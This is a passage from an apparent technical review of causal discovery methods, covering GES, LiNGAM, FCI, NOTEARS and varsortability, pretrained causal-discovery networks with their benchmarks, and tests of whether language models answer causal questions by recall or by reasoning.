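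Four variables allow 543 graphs without cycles, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Exact methods avoid scoring each graph separately, but they are feasible only up to about 30 variables. Greedy equivalence search (GES) therefore starts with no arrows and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most, until no addition helps. It then deletes arrows in the same way, since a later arrow can make an earlier one redundant.

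GES moves between equivalence classes instead of individual graphs, so it returns the same kind of output as PC. It also assumes faithfulness, no hidden confounders, and a score that suits the data. Under these assumptions, it finds the true class with unlimited data. With a finite sample, it can stop at a graph that no single addition or deletion improves, even though a better one exists.

GIES extends this search to experimental data, using a list of the variables that experimenters set in each dataset. When scoring how well a variable's causes explain it, GIES leaves out the data in which experimenters set that variable, because its usual causes had no influence there. For example, if *Y* changes when experimenters set *X* at random, *Y* → *X* now scores worse than *X* → *Y*. GIES also tries reversing arrows in a separate phase. It returns a class of graphs that is never larger than the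 observational one, and often smaller.

### Using non-Gaussian noise

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can return a fully directed graph using only observational data. It assumes linear effects, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden confounders, but not faithfulness.

The earlier example with two-valued noise showed that a regression in the wrong direction can leave errors whose size depends on the input. The general reason is that both the input and the error then contain the same noise terms. Let *X* := *N*₁ and *Y* := 0.8*X* + *N*₂, with noise variances of 1 and 0.36. If we predict *Y* from *X*, the error is *N*₂, which is independent of *X*. If we predict *X* from *Y*, the best prediction is 0.8*Y*, and

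- *Y* = 0.8*N*₁ + *N*₂
- *X* − 0.8*Y* = 0.36*N*₁ − 0.8*N*₂.

These two sums are uncorrelated, as the input and error of a least-squares regression always are. But the Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that two sums that share independent noise terms can be independent only if the shared terms are Gaussian. With any other noise, a sensitive enough test finds a dependence between *Y* and the error, which rules out the direction *Y* → *X*.

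A later version, DirectLiNGAM, applies this idea to many variables. It uses each variable in turn to predict all the others, and ranks first the variable most nearly independent of the resulting errors. It then subtracts that variable's influence from the rest and repeats the process until it has a complete causal order. Finally, it regresses each variable on those before it and drops the negligible weights.

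In an experiment by Kugler and colleagues with 50 variables and 1,000 cases, DirectLiNGAM's accuracy fell as they made the noise closer to Gaussian. This did not affect the accuracy of a score-based method that uses only variances and covariances.

### Hidden confounders

PC, GES, GIES and LiNGAM all assume that the data include every common cause. Suppose hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and drownings, but nobody recorded the weather. We do have the price of ice cream, which affects sales, and the number of lifeguards, which affects drownings. Suppose also that prices and staffing don't depend on the weather or on each other. The true graph is

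price → sales ← (weather) → drownings ← lifeguards.

PC correctly keeps three lines: price–sales, sales–drownings and drownings–lifeguards. Price and drownings are independent, so PC marks sales as a collider and draws drownings → sales. Sales and lifeguards are also independent, so it marks drownings as a collider and draws sales → drownings. The result depends on how the program resolves the conflict.

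GES must fit the same data with a graph of the four recorded variables. If the data are linear and Gaussian, three arrows are too few, and the best-scoring graphs have a fourth, such as one from price to drownings whose effect exactly cancels the effect of price through sales. Between sales and drownings, LiNGAM finds no direction in which the error is independent of the input, because the weather affects both. DirectLiNGAM still returns an order, because it picks the candidate least dependent on the errors.

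FCI (fast causal inference), from 1995, is an extension of PC that allows for hidden confounders. For this example, it returns

price ○→ sales ↔ drownings ←○ lifeguards.

An arrowhead means that the variable it points to does not cause the one at the other end. The double-headed arrow between sales and drownings therefore means that neither causes the other, so a hidden variable must affect both. The circle next to price means that the data don't determine that end, so price may cause sales, or a hidden variable may affect both. FCI runs additional independence tests because, when some causes are hidden, holding neighbouring variables fixed may not be enough to separate two variables. It still assumes faithfulness, and its answers are often less specific than PC's.

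### Finding a graph with gradients

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the step-by-step search with continuous optimisation. Their method, NOTEARS, represents a graph by a matrix *W*, in which the entry *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable *i* to variable *j*, and zero means no arrow. It minimises

(1/2*n*) ‖**X** − **X***W*‖² + λ Σ |*w*ᵢⱼ|

subject to the constraint

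*h*(*W*) = tr(*e*^(*W*∘*W*)) − *d* = 0.

Here **X** is the data table, with *n* cases and *d* variables. The first term is the squared error from predicting every variable as a weighted sum of the others, and the second pushes weak weights towards zero. Without the constraint, NOTEARS would use *X* to predict *Y* and *Y* to predict *X* at the same time, because both reduce the error.

The constraint works by adding up loops. The matrix *M* = *W*∘*W* contains the squared weights. Its exponential is the sum *I* + *M* + *M*²/2! + *M*³/3! + …, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. For every route of *k* arrows that returns to its starting point, the diagonal of *M*ᵏ includes the product of the squared weights along that route. The identity matrix *I* contributes *d* to the trace, which the formula subtracts. Because the weights are squared, positive and negative loops cannot cancel,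 so the remainder is zero only if the graph has no cycles.

For two variables with weights *a* for *X* → *Y* and *b* for *Y* → *X*, the constraint is

*h* = 2(*a*²*b*²/2! + *a*⁴*b*⁴/4! + …).

This is about 0.063 when both weights are 0.5, and zero whenever either weight is zero. Because *h* changes smoothly with the weights, NOTEARS can use its gradient. It minimises the loss plus a penalty on *h*, then repeats with a stronger penalty until *h* is practically zero, which usually takes fewer than ten rounds. Then it removes weights below a chosen threshold.

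Explicit causal discovery can use gradient-based training. NOTEARS is in effect a linear network trained with gradients to predict its own inputs, under the constraint that its weights form a graph without cycles.

In simulations, Zheng and colleagues found that NOTEARS did much better than a fast version of GES on graphs with many arrows. On real measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in immune cells, both methods produced graphs that were 22 changes away from the accepted graph, where a change adds, deletes or reverses an arrow. An empty graph would have been closer, at 20 changes, because the accepted graph has 20 arrows.

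### Sorting by variance

The constraint forces NOTEARS to choose between *X* → *Y* and *Y* → *X*, but the squared error determines which it prefers. A variable without causes contributes its whole variance to the error. If *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*, predicting either from the other leaves a share 1 − *r*² of its variance. The total errors are

- for *X* → *Y*: Var(*X*) + (1 − *r*²) Var(*Y*)
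- for *Y* → *X*: Var(*Y*) + (1 − *r*²) Var(*X*).

The first minus the second is *r*²(Var(*X*) − Var(*Y*)). The squared error is therefore always lower for an arrow from the variable with less variance to the one with more.

In the earlier example, *Y* := 0.8*X* + noise with equal noise variances, least squares therefore picks the right direction, with a total error of 2 against 2.25 for the reverse. If we record *X* in units a tenth the size, the totals become 101 and 62.6, and least squares picks the wrong direction.

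Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this preference happens to be right in most of the simulations used to test such methods. A typical simulation draws the strength of each arrow at random between 0.5 and 2, with a random sign. When the strength is above 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the effect generally has more variance than the cause. Variance also builds up along a chain, because each variable adds its own noise to what it receives from its causes.

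They measured this pattern with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. In the chain *X*₁ → *X*₂ → *X*₃ with variances 1, 3 and 2, the paths from *X*₁ to *X*₂ and from *X*₁ to *X*₃ lead to a higher variance, but the path from *X*₂ to *X*₃ leads to a lower one, so varsortability is 2/3. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that variance carries no information about the order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations and above 0.71 in the nonlinear ones.

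To test how much this information helps, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple method called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on those before it, and keeps the arrows with substantial weights. In their simulations it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a related gradient-based method. When they standardised the data by rescaling every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances did far worse, and failed to recover even the Markov equivalence class. PC, GES and DirectLiNGAM don't depend on the variables' units, so in principle standardising doesn't affect them.

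The order of the variances counts as a shortcut because it predicts causal direction in the simulations but stops doing so when somebody changes the units, which doesn't affect what causes what. NOTEARS has a preference for this shortcut built into its loss, rather than learning it from examples. But researchers who choose between algorithms by their scores on such simulations will tend to choose the ones that exploit it.

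The shortcut also makes the output easy to manipulate. In *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022) rescaled the variables in simulated three-variable chains, forks and colliders to make NOTEARS return arrow directions they had chosen in advance. All their attempts succeeded when they could rescale every variable. For example, when they gave the middle variable of a chain the largest variance, NOTEARS returned a collider with an extra arrow between the two ends.

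Yi, He and colleagues (2025) later compared several methods in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, using simulated linear data with ten variables and about 20 arrows. They chose each method's settings to suit the dataset and counted undirected lines as if they pointed the right way. The table gives the average number of changes needed to reach the true graph, so an empty graph would score about 20.

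| Method | Original data | Standardised data | Data with hidden confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 12.4 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| GES | 13.8 | 13.8 | 25.9 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 18.0 | 8.5 |
| Sorting by variance | 11.2 | 30.7 | 17.6 |
| Random graph | 25.6 | 26.7 | 27.9 |

NOTEARS was the best of these methods on the original data, but only slightly better than an empty graph after the data were standardised. Sorting by variance scored much worse than NOTEARS on the original data. The two were much closer when scored by how many intervention effects the graph gets wrong, which depends mainly on the causal order. Sorting scored 8.4 and NOTEARS 1.8, compared with 40.9 for PC. Variance therefore revealed most of the order, but NOTEARS was better at selecting the arrows.

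Time-series benchmarks have the same problem. *Composable Causality* (2026) measured a varsortability of 0.93 in one of them. On that benchmark, sorting variables by variance had an F1 score of 0.93, and DYNOTEARS, the time-series version of NOTEARS, had 0.99. This is a reason to be cautious about DYNOTEARS's high scores in the earlier comparison with transformers.

### A partial rebuttal

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, agreed that these methods fail on standardised data, but disputed the explanation. With more than two variables, high varsortability doesn't guarantee that least squares finds the right graph. Their counterexample amounts to the following model, with the variables renamed:

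- *A* := noise of variance 0.5
- *B* := 0.5*A* + noise of variance 1
- *C* := *A* + 0.5*B* + noise of variance 0.5

The variances of *A*, *B* and *C* are 0.5, 1.125 and about 1.53, so varsortability is 1. The true graph has a total squared error of 2, the sum of the three noise variances. Reversing the arrow between *B* and *C* lowers the total to about 1.92. In 100 simulations with a million cases each, NOTEARS, GOLEM and an exhaustive search with the least-squares score all returned the graph with the reversed arrow.

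Ng and colleagues suggest that the key factor in the methods' performance is the noise ratio, the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. An earlier theorem guarantees that least squares finds the true graph if this ratio is close enough to 1, and many simulations use equal noise variances. Standardising divides each variable's noise variance by its total variance, which is usually larger further down the graph. In simulations with 50 variables and an average degree of 4, standardising raised the ratio from 1 to about 2,000. The methods also performed worse on unstandardised data as the ratio rose.

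This explanation accounts for more of the results, since it covers the three-variable case and gives a reason why NOTEARS can beat simple sorting. But the results still depend on units, because changing the units of one variable also changes the noise ratio. On either explanation, NOTEARS succeeded because the simulated data had a scale that real data may lack.

The rebuttal's second argument concerns a version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances. On graphs with 50 variables and a varsortability of 0.97, the graphs this version produced when started from an empty graph needed about 120 changes to match the true ones, while an empty graph needed only 50. Those from PC needed 1.6, and those from the fast version of GES needed 0.6. Ng and colleagues cite this as evidence against the claim that high varsortability helps such methods. However, Reisach and colleagues had already calculated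 that high varsortability would push this version's first gradient steps in the wrong direction, and found that standardising the data improved its results.

When Ng and colleagues started the same version of GOLEM from the graph that fast GES had found, it performed about as well as fast GES, whether or not they standardised the data. The poor results therefore seem to come from gradient descent settling on a bad solution near its starting point. In this setting, a discrete search was better at finding the graph.

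### Artefact or assumption

Standardising a benchmark removes the information in the variances, but other patterns remain. Reisach and colleagues generated chains of ten variables, standardised them, and tried to guess the causal direction. Variables further along a chain tend to correlate more strongly with their neighbours, because their own noise is small compared with the variation passed down from earlier variables. Choosing the direction in which the correlations grew was right 97% of the time, on chains whose edges PC and GES would leave undirected.

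*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in general graphs. The share of a variable's variance that the other variables can predict, *R*², also tends to increase along the causal order. Changing the units doesn't affect *R*², so an algorithm can exploit this pattern even on standardised data.

Researchers still disagree about whether exploiting varsortability is cheating. Kugler and colleagues argue that high varsortability could be an assumption like any other. The assumption of equal noise variances also depends on the units, yet researchers accept it as a basis for identifying a graph. Kugler and colleagues also point out that removing one pattern can introduce another. For example, one way of generating standardised data restricts the strengths of the arrows to a range where effects are more likely to nearly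 cancel, which puts methods that rely on faithfulness at a disadvantage.

Their own experiment shows that the choice of test graphs can decide which method does better. They compared DirectLiNGAM with FLOP, a score-based method that can only find a Markov equivalence class, so they picked a graph from that class at random. The noise was non-Gaussian, as DirectLiNGAM requires. On random graphs with 50 variables, FLOP still did better, because the equivalence classes were so small that few arrow directions had to be guessed. On chains of 50 variables, where the equivalence class leaves the direction of every arrow undetermined, DirectLiNGAM did better.

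Evidence from real systems is mixed on whether the assumption about variances holds. Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57 for the protein data, close to the 0.5 at which variance gives no information about causal order, and most algorithms did about as well there as a random order or an empty graph. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites two real time-series datasets with varsortability at opposite extremes, one on river flow and one from a laboratory device with known causes. Varsortability can be calculated only from a known causal graph, so a scientist who needs an algorithm to find the graph can't use it to check whether sorting by variance is safe.

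## Networks pretrained to output causal graphs

With each of the algorithms above, a researcher has to choose the assumptions. A newer approach trains a network to do causal discovery from examples. Real datasets with known causal graphs are too rare to serve as examples, so researchers simulate them:

1. Draw a random SCM, consisting of a graph, a function for each variable and the noise distributions.
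2. Generate a dataset from it, typically with a few hundred to a few thousand rows.
3. Give the dataset to the network, which outputs a probability for every possible arrow.
4. Compute the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true graph, and adjust the network by gradient descent.
5. Repeat this with thousands or millions of other SCMs.
6. Apply the finished network to a new dataset, without any retraining.

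The result is a pretrained discovery model. Its training target is the graph, so its loss rewards correct arrows directly, unlike the loss of a network trained to predict data. (Related pretrained models estimate the size of an effect instead of a graph, as Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, explain.)

### The simulator supplies the assumptions

Suppose that many of the simulated SCMs could have produced a certain dataset, and that 80% of them contain the arrow *X* → *Y*. The output with the lowest expected loss is then 0.8. In general, the best possible network gives each graph *G* a probability of

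P(*G* | data) ∝ Σ P(data | φ) P(φ),

summed over the SCMs φ whose graph is *G*, where P(φ) is how often the simulator draws φ. The simulator is therefore a prior, and it settles any case that the data leave open. Some prior is necessary because, as Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *CDFM*, any joint distribution of two variables fits some SCM in either direction.

*Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with CSIvA, an early pretrained discovery model. One test used two SCMs. In the first, *X* causes *Y* through *Y* := −*X* + noise, where *X* and the noise follow the skewed Gumbel distribution. In the second, *Y* causes *X* through *X* := log(1 + *e*^(−*Y*)) + noise, with distributions chosen so that it produces exactly the same data. A network trained on only one of the SCMs identified the causal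 direction in new data from that SCM, but a network trained on an equal mix of both was wrong about half the time. Because the two SCMs produce identical data, either single-SCM network would give the same answer with the same confidence if the other SCM had produced the data, and it would be wrong.

On linear Gaussian data, where every SCM has an equally good rival in the opposite direction, none of their networks beat a coin toss.

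Exact ties like the Gumbel example are rare among SCMs with additive noise. In *DAG-FM*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) proved that an ideal network with unlimited data will find the true graph if its simulator draws only from four families of mechanism. These are linear effects with non-Gaussian noise, nonlinear effects with additive noise, effects where the cause also changes the amount of noise, and additive-noise effects then passed through a further nonlinear function. The theorem also requires faithfulness, no hidden confounders and some technical conditions. However, the team also trained its model on a fifth, more general family that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also can't show that a real system belongs to one of the simulated families.

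### Unfamiliar kinds of SCM

If the simulator supplies the assumptions, a network should do badly on kinds of SCM that the simulator never generated. To test this, Montagna and colleagues trained CSIvA networks on 15,000 datasets, each with 1,500 rows and two variables. Some networks saw only linear effects, some only nonlinear effects with additive noise, and some only effects with a further nonlinear step. Most of the networks were almost always right on new data of the kind they had trained on, but on the other kinds the networks did about as well as random guessing.

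Mixing different kinds of SCM in training, without increasing the number of training datasets, cut the error rate on linear and nonlinear data from about 50% to about 20%. Mixing six noise distributions brought the error rate below 10% for most types of noise. The mixtures seem to have helped by exposing the network to more kinds of SCM during training, so these results are not strong evidence that a network can extrapolate to kinds it has never seen.

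Later developers therefore made their simulators much broader. *TabCausal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a narrow simulator teaches a network shortcuts that work only for a few types of graph, mechanism or noise. In *Arrow*, Thompson, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on more than 100 million simulated datasets, then changed one ingredient of the simulator at a time. Accuracy fell most with new types of function, which they made from splines, and only modestly with new types of graph or noise.

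### From CSIvA and AVICI to the 2026 models

CSIvA outputs the graph one entry at a time, so each entry can depend on earlier ones. AVICI, from 2022, outputs all the arrow probabilities at once. AVICI's attention layers alternate between comparing the variables within a row and comparing the rows of a variable. It then summarises each variable as a vector and scores every ordered pair of vectors. Neither design prevents cycles in the output.

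Arrow has a similar structure but can't output a cycle. It processes a table as follows:

1. A linear layer turns each number in the table into a vector.
2. Within each row, attention lets the variables exchange information.
3. For each variable, a few learned summary vectors attend to all the rows, and the network merges them into one vector.
4. Attention between these vectors lets each variable's summary take account of the others.
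5. One output layer gives each pair of variables a probability ν that an arrow joins them in either direction. Another gives each variable a score *s* for how early it comes in the causal order.

The probability of an arrow from *j* to *k* is

P(*j* → *k*) = ν*ⱼₖ* × 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*s*ⱼ − *s*ₖ))).

For example, if ν is 0.9 and *j* and *k* have scores of 2 and 0, the probability is 0.79 for *j* → *k* and 0.11 for *k* → *j*. For the final graph, Arrow keeps every pair with ν above 0.5 and points the arrow from the higher score to the lower. The arrows all follow a single order, so they can't form a loop. The network has no information about the positions of rows or columns, so shuffling the columns only relabels the graph. The simulator also standardises each variable as it generates it, so the network can't use the shortcut of sorting variables by variance.

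The other 2026 models add different kinds of information. TabCausal's input marks every value that an experimenter set, so the model can use interventional data. CDFM accepts tables with missing values and can mark pairs of variables as confounded. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) receives 45 precomputed statistics for the variable pairs, including correlations and measures of asymmetry between the two directions. It also has a component that compares triples of variables, where chains and colliders can be detected.

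FoundCause needs these ready-made statistics. It had an average F1 score of 0.531 on 14 real and partly simulated datasets, but when Blöbaum and colleagues retrained it without the statistics, its score fell to 0.169, so this network learned little from the raw table alone. Gradient descent can learn more than that without such statistics, since an updated version of TabCausal, which doesn't use them, scored 0.509 on the same datasets.

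FoundCause also estimates the probability that a hidden variable affects both members of a pair, but these estimates are still poor. Blöbaum and colleagues hid 15% of the variables in each of the 14 datasets and checked which pairs each method flagged as confounded. FoundCause's F1 score was 0.087, compared with 0.064 for FCI and 0.052 for CDFM. Retraining FoundCause without the confounder component raised its F1 score for arrows from 0.531 to 0.571.

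### Comparing 18 methods

The TabCausal team also built the broadest comparison so far. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, tested 18 methods on data from 1,200 SCMs, of three types:

- 1,000 synthetic systems, with 10 to 100 unnamed variables and randomly drawn graphs and mechanisms;
- 100 operational systems, which imitate real processes, such as how wildfire smoke leads to shelter alerts, indoor air pollution and respiratory symptoms;
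- 100 formula-based systems, built around scientific equations, such as the one that converts air pressure at a weather station to sea-level pressure.

Language models helped write the last two types, following human outlines. The data come from simulations of the finished SCMs, so the true graph is always known. Each method received 1,000 rows of standardised observational data. The table gives average F1 scores for ten of the methods.

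| Method | Synthetic | Operational | Formula-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Arrow (pretrained) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| AVICI (pretrained) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
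| Random-order regression | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Random-order regression is a control that puts the variables in a random order and regresses each one on those before it. NOTEARS did no better than this control by F1, presumably in part because standardising the data removes the variance pattern that NOTEARS relies on. But NOTEARS drew far fewer false arrows. On the operational systems, its graphs were on average 38 changes away from the true graphs, compared with 93 for the control.

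FoundCause had the highest F1 score on all three types, but its graphs still contain many errors. The formula-based systems have 33 arrows on average, so a graph with no arrows would be 33 changes away from the truth. FoundCause's graphs were no better than that, at 33.4 changes, while GIES's were 36.7 changes away and TabCausal's were 29.5. F1 gives credit for each true arrow found, whereas the number of changes counts a false arrow as heavily as a missing one. On the operational systems, which have about 40 arrows, FoundCause did better than an empty graph, at 26.8 changes.

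More data of the same kind would not help much. On synthetic systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 score rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000.

### Scoring undirected lines

The F1 score in this comparison requires a direction for every line, but PC and GIES leave some lines undirected, so Li and colleagues assigned the missing directions at random. Suppose the true graph has ten arrows, and GIES finds all ten lines, directs six correctly and leaves four undirected. Random assignment gets two of the four right on average, which gives GIES an F1 score of 0.8, although its original output contained no errors.

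The pretrained models also have to guess such directions, but they were trained on simulated systems, and if the test systems resemble those, the guesses can be right more than half the time. Part of FoundCause's lead over GIES could therefore come from a prior that suits the test. A scientist who would rather see an undirected edge than a guess might prefer GIES.

### Overlap between training and test systems

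A pretrained model may score well because its simulated training data resembled the benchmark. Arrow's accuracy relative to other pretrained models depended on the test systems. In Thompson and colleagues' own experiments, Arrow was generally more accurate than AVICI and SEA. In CausalArena, AVICI did better than Arrow on formula-based systems, and SEA did better than Arrow on the other two types.

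Li and colleagues checked which types of graph, mechanism and noise each model's developers had documented in its training data. FoundCause's training covered 13 of the 16 mechanism types in the synthetic systems, TabCausal's covered 8, and Arrow's and AVICI's covered 2 each. They compared each model with the average of four methods that search for graphs, including PC and GIES. FoundCause's F1 score was about 60% higher than this average on both documented and undocumented types. TabCausal's lead was about 4 percentage points smaller on undocumented types.

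These small differences suggest that overlap doesn't explain the ranking, but the check is weak. Each synthetic system mixes 2 to 10 types of mechanism, and its score counts towards every type it contains. The score for an undocumented mechanism therefore also includes many arrows with documented mechanisms. FoundCause's score of 0.63 on the operational systems is better evidence, since the team wrote those systems separately from the synthetic generator. The team has published half of the systems, which future models may train on, and is holding back the rest for later tests.

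### Adding interventional data

Li and colleagues made a second version of each dataset, in which 200 of the 1,000 rows came from interventions. The interventional rows didn't change the average F1 scores of GIES and TabCausal on synthetic systems. On operational systems, GIES's score rose from 0.55 to 0.57 and TabCausal's from 0.42 to 0.45. The gains were larger on formula-based systems, where GIES's score rose from 0.47 to 0.52, TabCausal's from 0.47 to 0.53 and AVICI's from 0.33 to 0.41. FoundCause can't use interventional data.

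The gains may be small partly because the experiments covered few variables. The simulated experimenters could set about 4 of the 23 variables in the operational systems and about 6 variables in the formula-based systems. Repeating experiments on the same variables adds little information about arrows elsewhere in the graph. In a test on 30-variable systems, raising the number of interventional rows from 200 to 800 increased GIES's score only from 0.480 to 0.506 and TabCausal's from 0.539 to 0.542.

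Interventions can help much more than this. On the TabCausal paper's own collection of 100 named systems, GIES's F1 score rose from 0.70 with observational data to 0.88 when the data included interventions.

### Real measurements

The ranking changed when Li and colleagues applied the same methods to 13 real tables with published causal graphs. With observational data, CDFM had the highest average F1 score, at 0.39, followed by TabCausal at 0.34. FoundCause fell to 0.21. Blöbaum and colleagues reported a much higher score for FoundCause, 0.531, but they used a different collection of 14 datasets, some of them partly simulated. Scores also varied widely between tables. Experts drew some of the published graphs, so when a method's output differs from the graph, the graph may be wrong.

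FoundCause did better on the real pairs of the Tübingen benchmark, where it was right on 78 of 102 (76.5%). Giving less weight to pairs from the same source lowered its accuracy to 68.4%, slightly below the roughly 70% of the best method designed for pairs. FoundCause trained only on simulated data, so some of the asymmetries it learned there also occur in real measurements.

Seven of the 13 real tables included interventional rows. Two of the seven are from the Causal Chambers, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel built as test devices. A computer sets variables such as fan speed or light colour and records the sensor readings, so the true causes are better known than in most real systems. Across the seven tables, TabCausal had the highest average F1 score, 0.46, when it received the interventional rows. AVICI also did better with these rows than without them, while GIES's score barely changed.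 PC ran out of time on the tables from both devices, so Li and colleagues reran it with at most 200 rows.

Gene networks are a harder test because nobody knows the true graph. CausalBench, which Chevalley and colleagues published in 2025, uses measurements from single cells in which experimenters had suppressed individual genes. If a method draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, suppressing A should change the activity of B. The benchmark checks this with data the method hasn't seen, though the check can't separate direct effects from indirect ones. Chevalley and colleagues found that methods with access to interventional data did no better than methods with only observational data, contrary to results on simulated systems, and that many methods did not scale to the large number of genes. Their evaluation predates the 2026 pretrained models.

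## How language models answer causal questions

A pretrained causal discovery model receives only a table of numbers, but a language model may have been trained on text that describes the variables. The language model can therefore reach the right answer to a causal question in at least three ways.

| Route | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Yes |
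| Applying rules to a given graph | Severity affects who gets a treatment and who recovers, and the treatment affects recovery. Half of all patients are severe cases. Of the mild cases, 90% recover with the treatment and 80% without it. Of the severe cases, 50% recover with it and 40% without it. Overall, 58% of treated and 72% of untreated patients recover. Would more patients recover if everyone had the treatment than if nobody did? | Yes, 70% against 60% |
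| Inferring a graph from data | *A* and *C* correlate, and so do *B* and *C*. *A* and *B* are independent, but they correlate among cases with the same *C*. Does *C* cause *A*? | No, assuming faithfulness, because *C* is a collider |

The answer to the second question depends on the graph. If severity were an effect of the treatment instead of a reason for it, and nothing confounded the treatment with recovery, the same figures would mean that 58% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, and 72% if nobody were.

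Recalling claims from training text can be a good source of causal knowledge for a language model. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that the causal claims in scientific text track real causal structure because their writers understand that structure. But recall can't help with variables nobody has written about, and it gives the wrong answer when a particular case is an exception to the recalled claim.

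### The causal parrots dispute

In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported strong results for GPT models on everyday causal questions, such as which of two named variables affects the other. Zečević and colleagues objected the same year that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text without having a causal model. High scores on familiar variables could come from either causal reasoning or recall, so other researchers wrote questions that models should not be able to answer by recall alone.

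One such test is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Its program picks a causal graph and probabilities, puts them into a short story, and calculates the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The questions resemble the treatment example and cover all three of Pearl's levels. Chang and Geng quote the original scores as 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing.

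Corr2Cause, published in 2024, poses the third kind of question in words. The prompt lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model has to judge whether a causal claim follows. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, describes the models' original performance as near chance.

### Replacing the names

If a model answers CLadder questions from the graph and the numbers, the variables' names shouldn't affect its answers. In *Caliper* (June 2026), Yu and Zhou tested this by replacing names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders such as *X*₁ and *X*₂. They did the same with two collections of everyday questions, CRASS (counterfactuals) and e-CARE (causes and effects). They tested five small open-weight models (3.8 to 14 billion parameters) and nine large ones (at least 70 billion), all of which had to answer without reasoning first.

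| Questions | Small models: original | Small models: renamed | Large models: original | Large models: renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventions | 61.8% | 54.2% | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS | 74.8% | 47.8% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 68.3% | 57.2% | 81.1% | 63.0% |

(The small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out one model that gave the same answer to every question.)

Part of the fall in accuracy on CLadder probably does come from the models' reliance on recall. Among the small models, accuracy fell by 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on those about smoking, but rose by about 9 on stories about water, where models are less able to take the answer from training text. Yu and Zhou also point out that renaming made no difference on association questions, or on questions that already used nonsense words. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because the small models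 scored close to 50% on both kinds of question before the renaming and so had little accuracy to lose.

The renaming sometimes removed useful information too. In one of Yu and Zhou's examples, "freckles" becomes *X*₃ in the premises, but the question is about *X*₂. In another, "drink coffee" stays in the premises but becomes "*X*₂ coffee" in the question. Yu and Zhou chose these examples for their large drops in confidence, so they may not be typical, but the renaming changed the meaning of at least some questions.

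The questions in CRASS and e-CARE come without a graph or probabilities, and the procedure replaced every noun in them. A question such as "What would have happened if the man had drunk poison instead of water?" would become "What would have happened if the *X*₁ had drunk *X*₂ instead of *X*₃?", which nobody could answer. The large drops in performance on these two collections are therefore poor evidence about causal reasoning.

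Reasoning before answering seems to reduce the dependence on names. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no valid answer. In a pilot experiment, Akiba (2026, *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs*) gave one model the same numbers with either meaningful or coded labels. The model reliably chose the right causal structure with meaningful labels but often failed with coded ones.

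### Reasoning models and the patterns in CLadder

CLadder can itself generate questions with nonsense words, which avoids the damage that renaming causes. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on such questions, 95.2% on questions whose causal relations contradict common sense, and 94.7% on a new set of 9,866 ordinary questions. This model evidently does not need familiar names to answer CLadder's questions.

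Clarke and colleagues still doubt that the high scores reflect causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, such as their length, the first two probabilities and whether the word "increase" appears. The forest scored 86.8%, more than any GPT model that answered without reasoning. The table also shows the scores on deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules determine what would have happened.

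| Model | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% |

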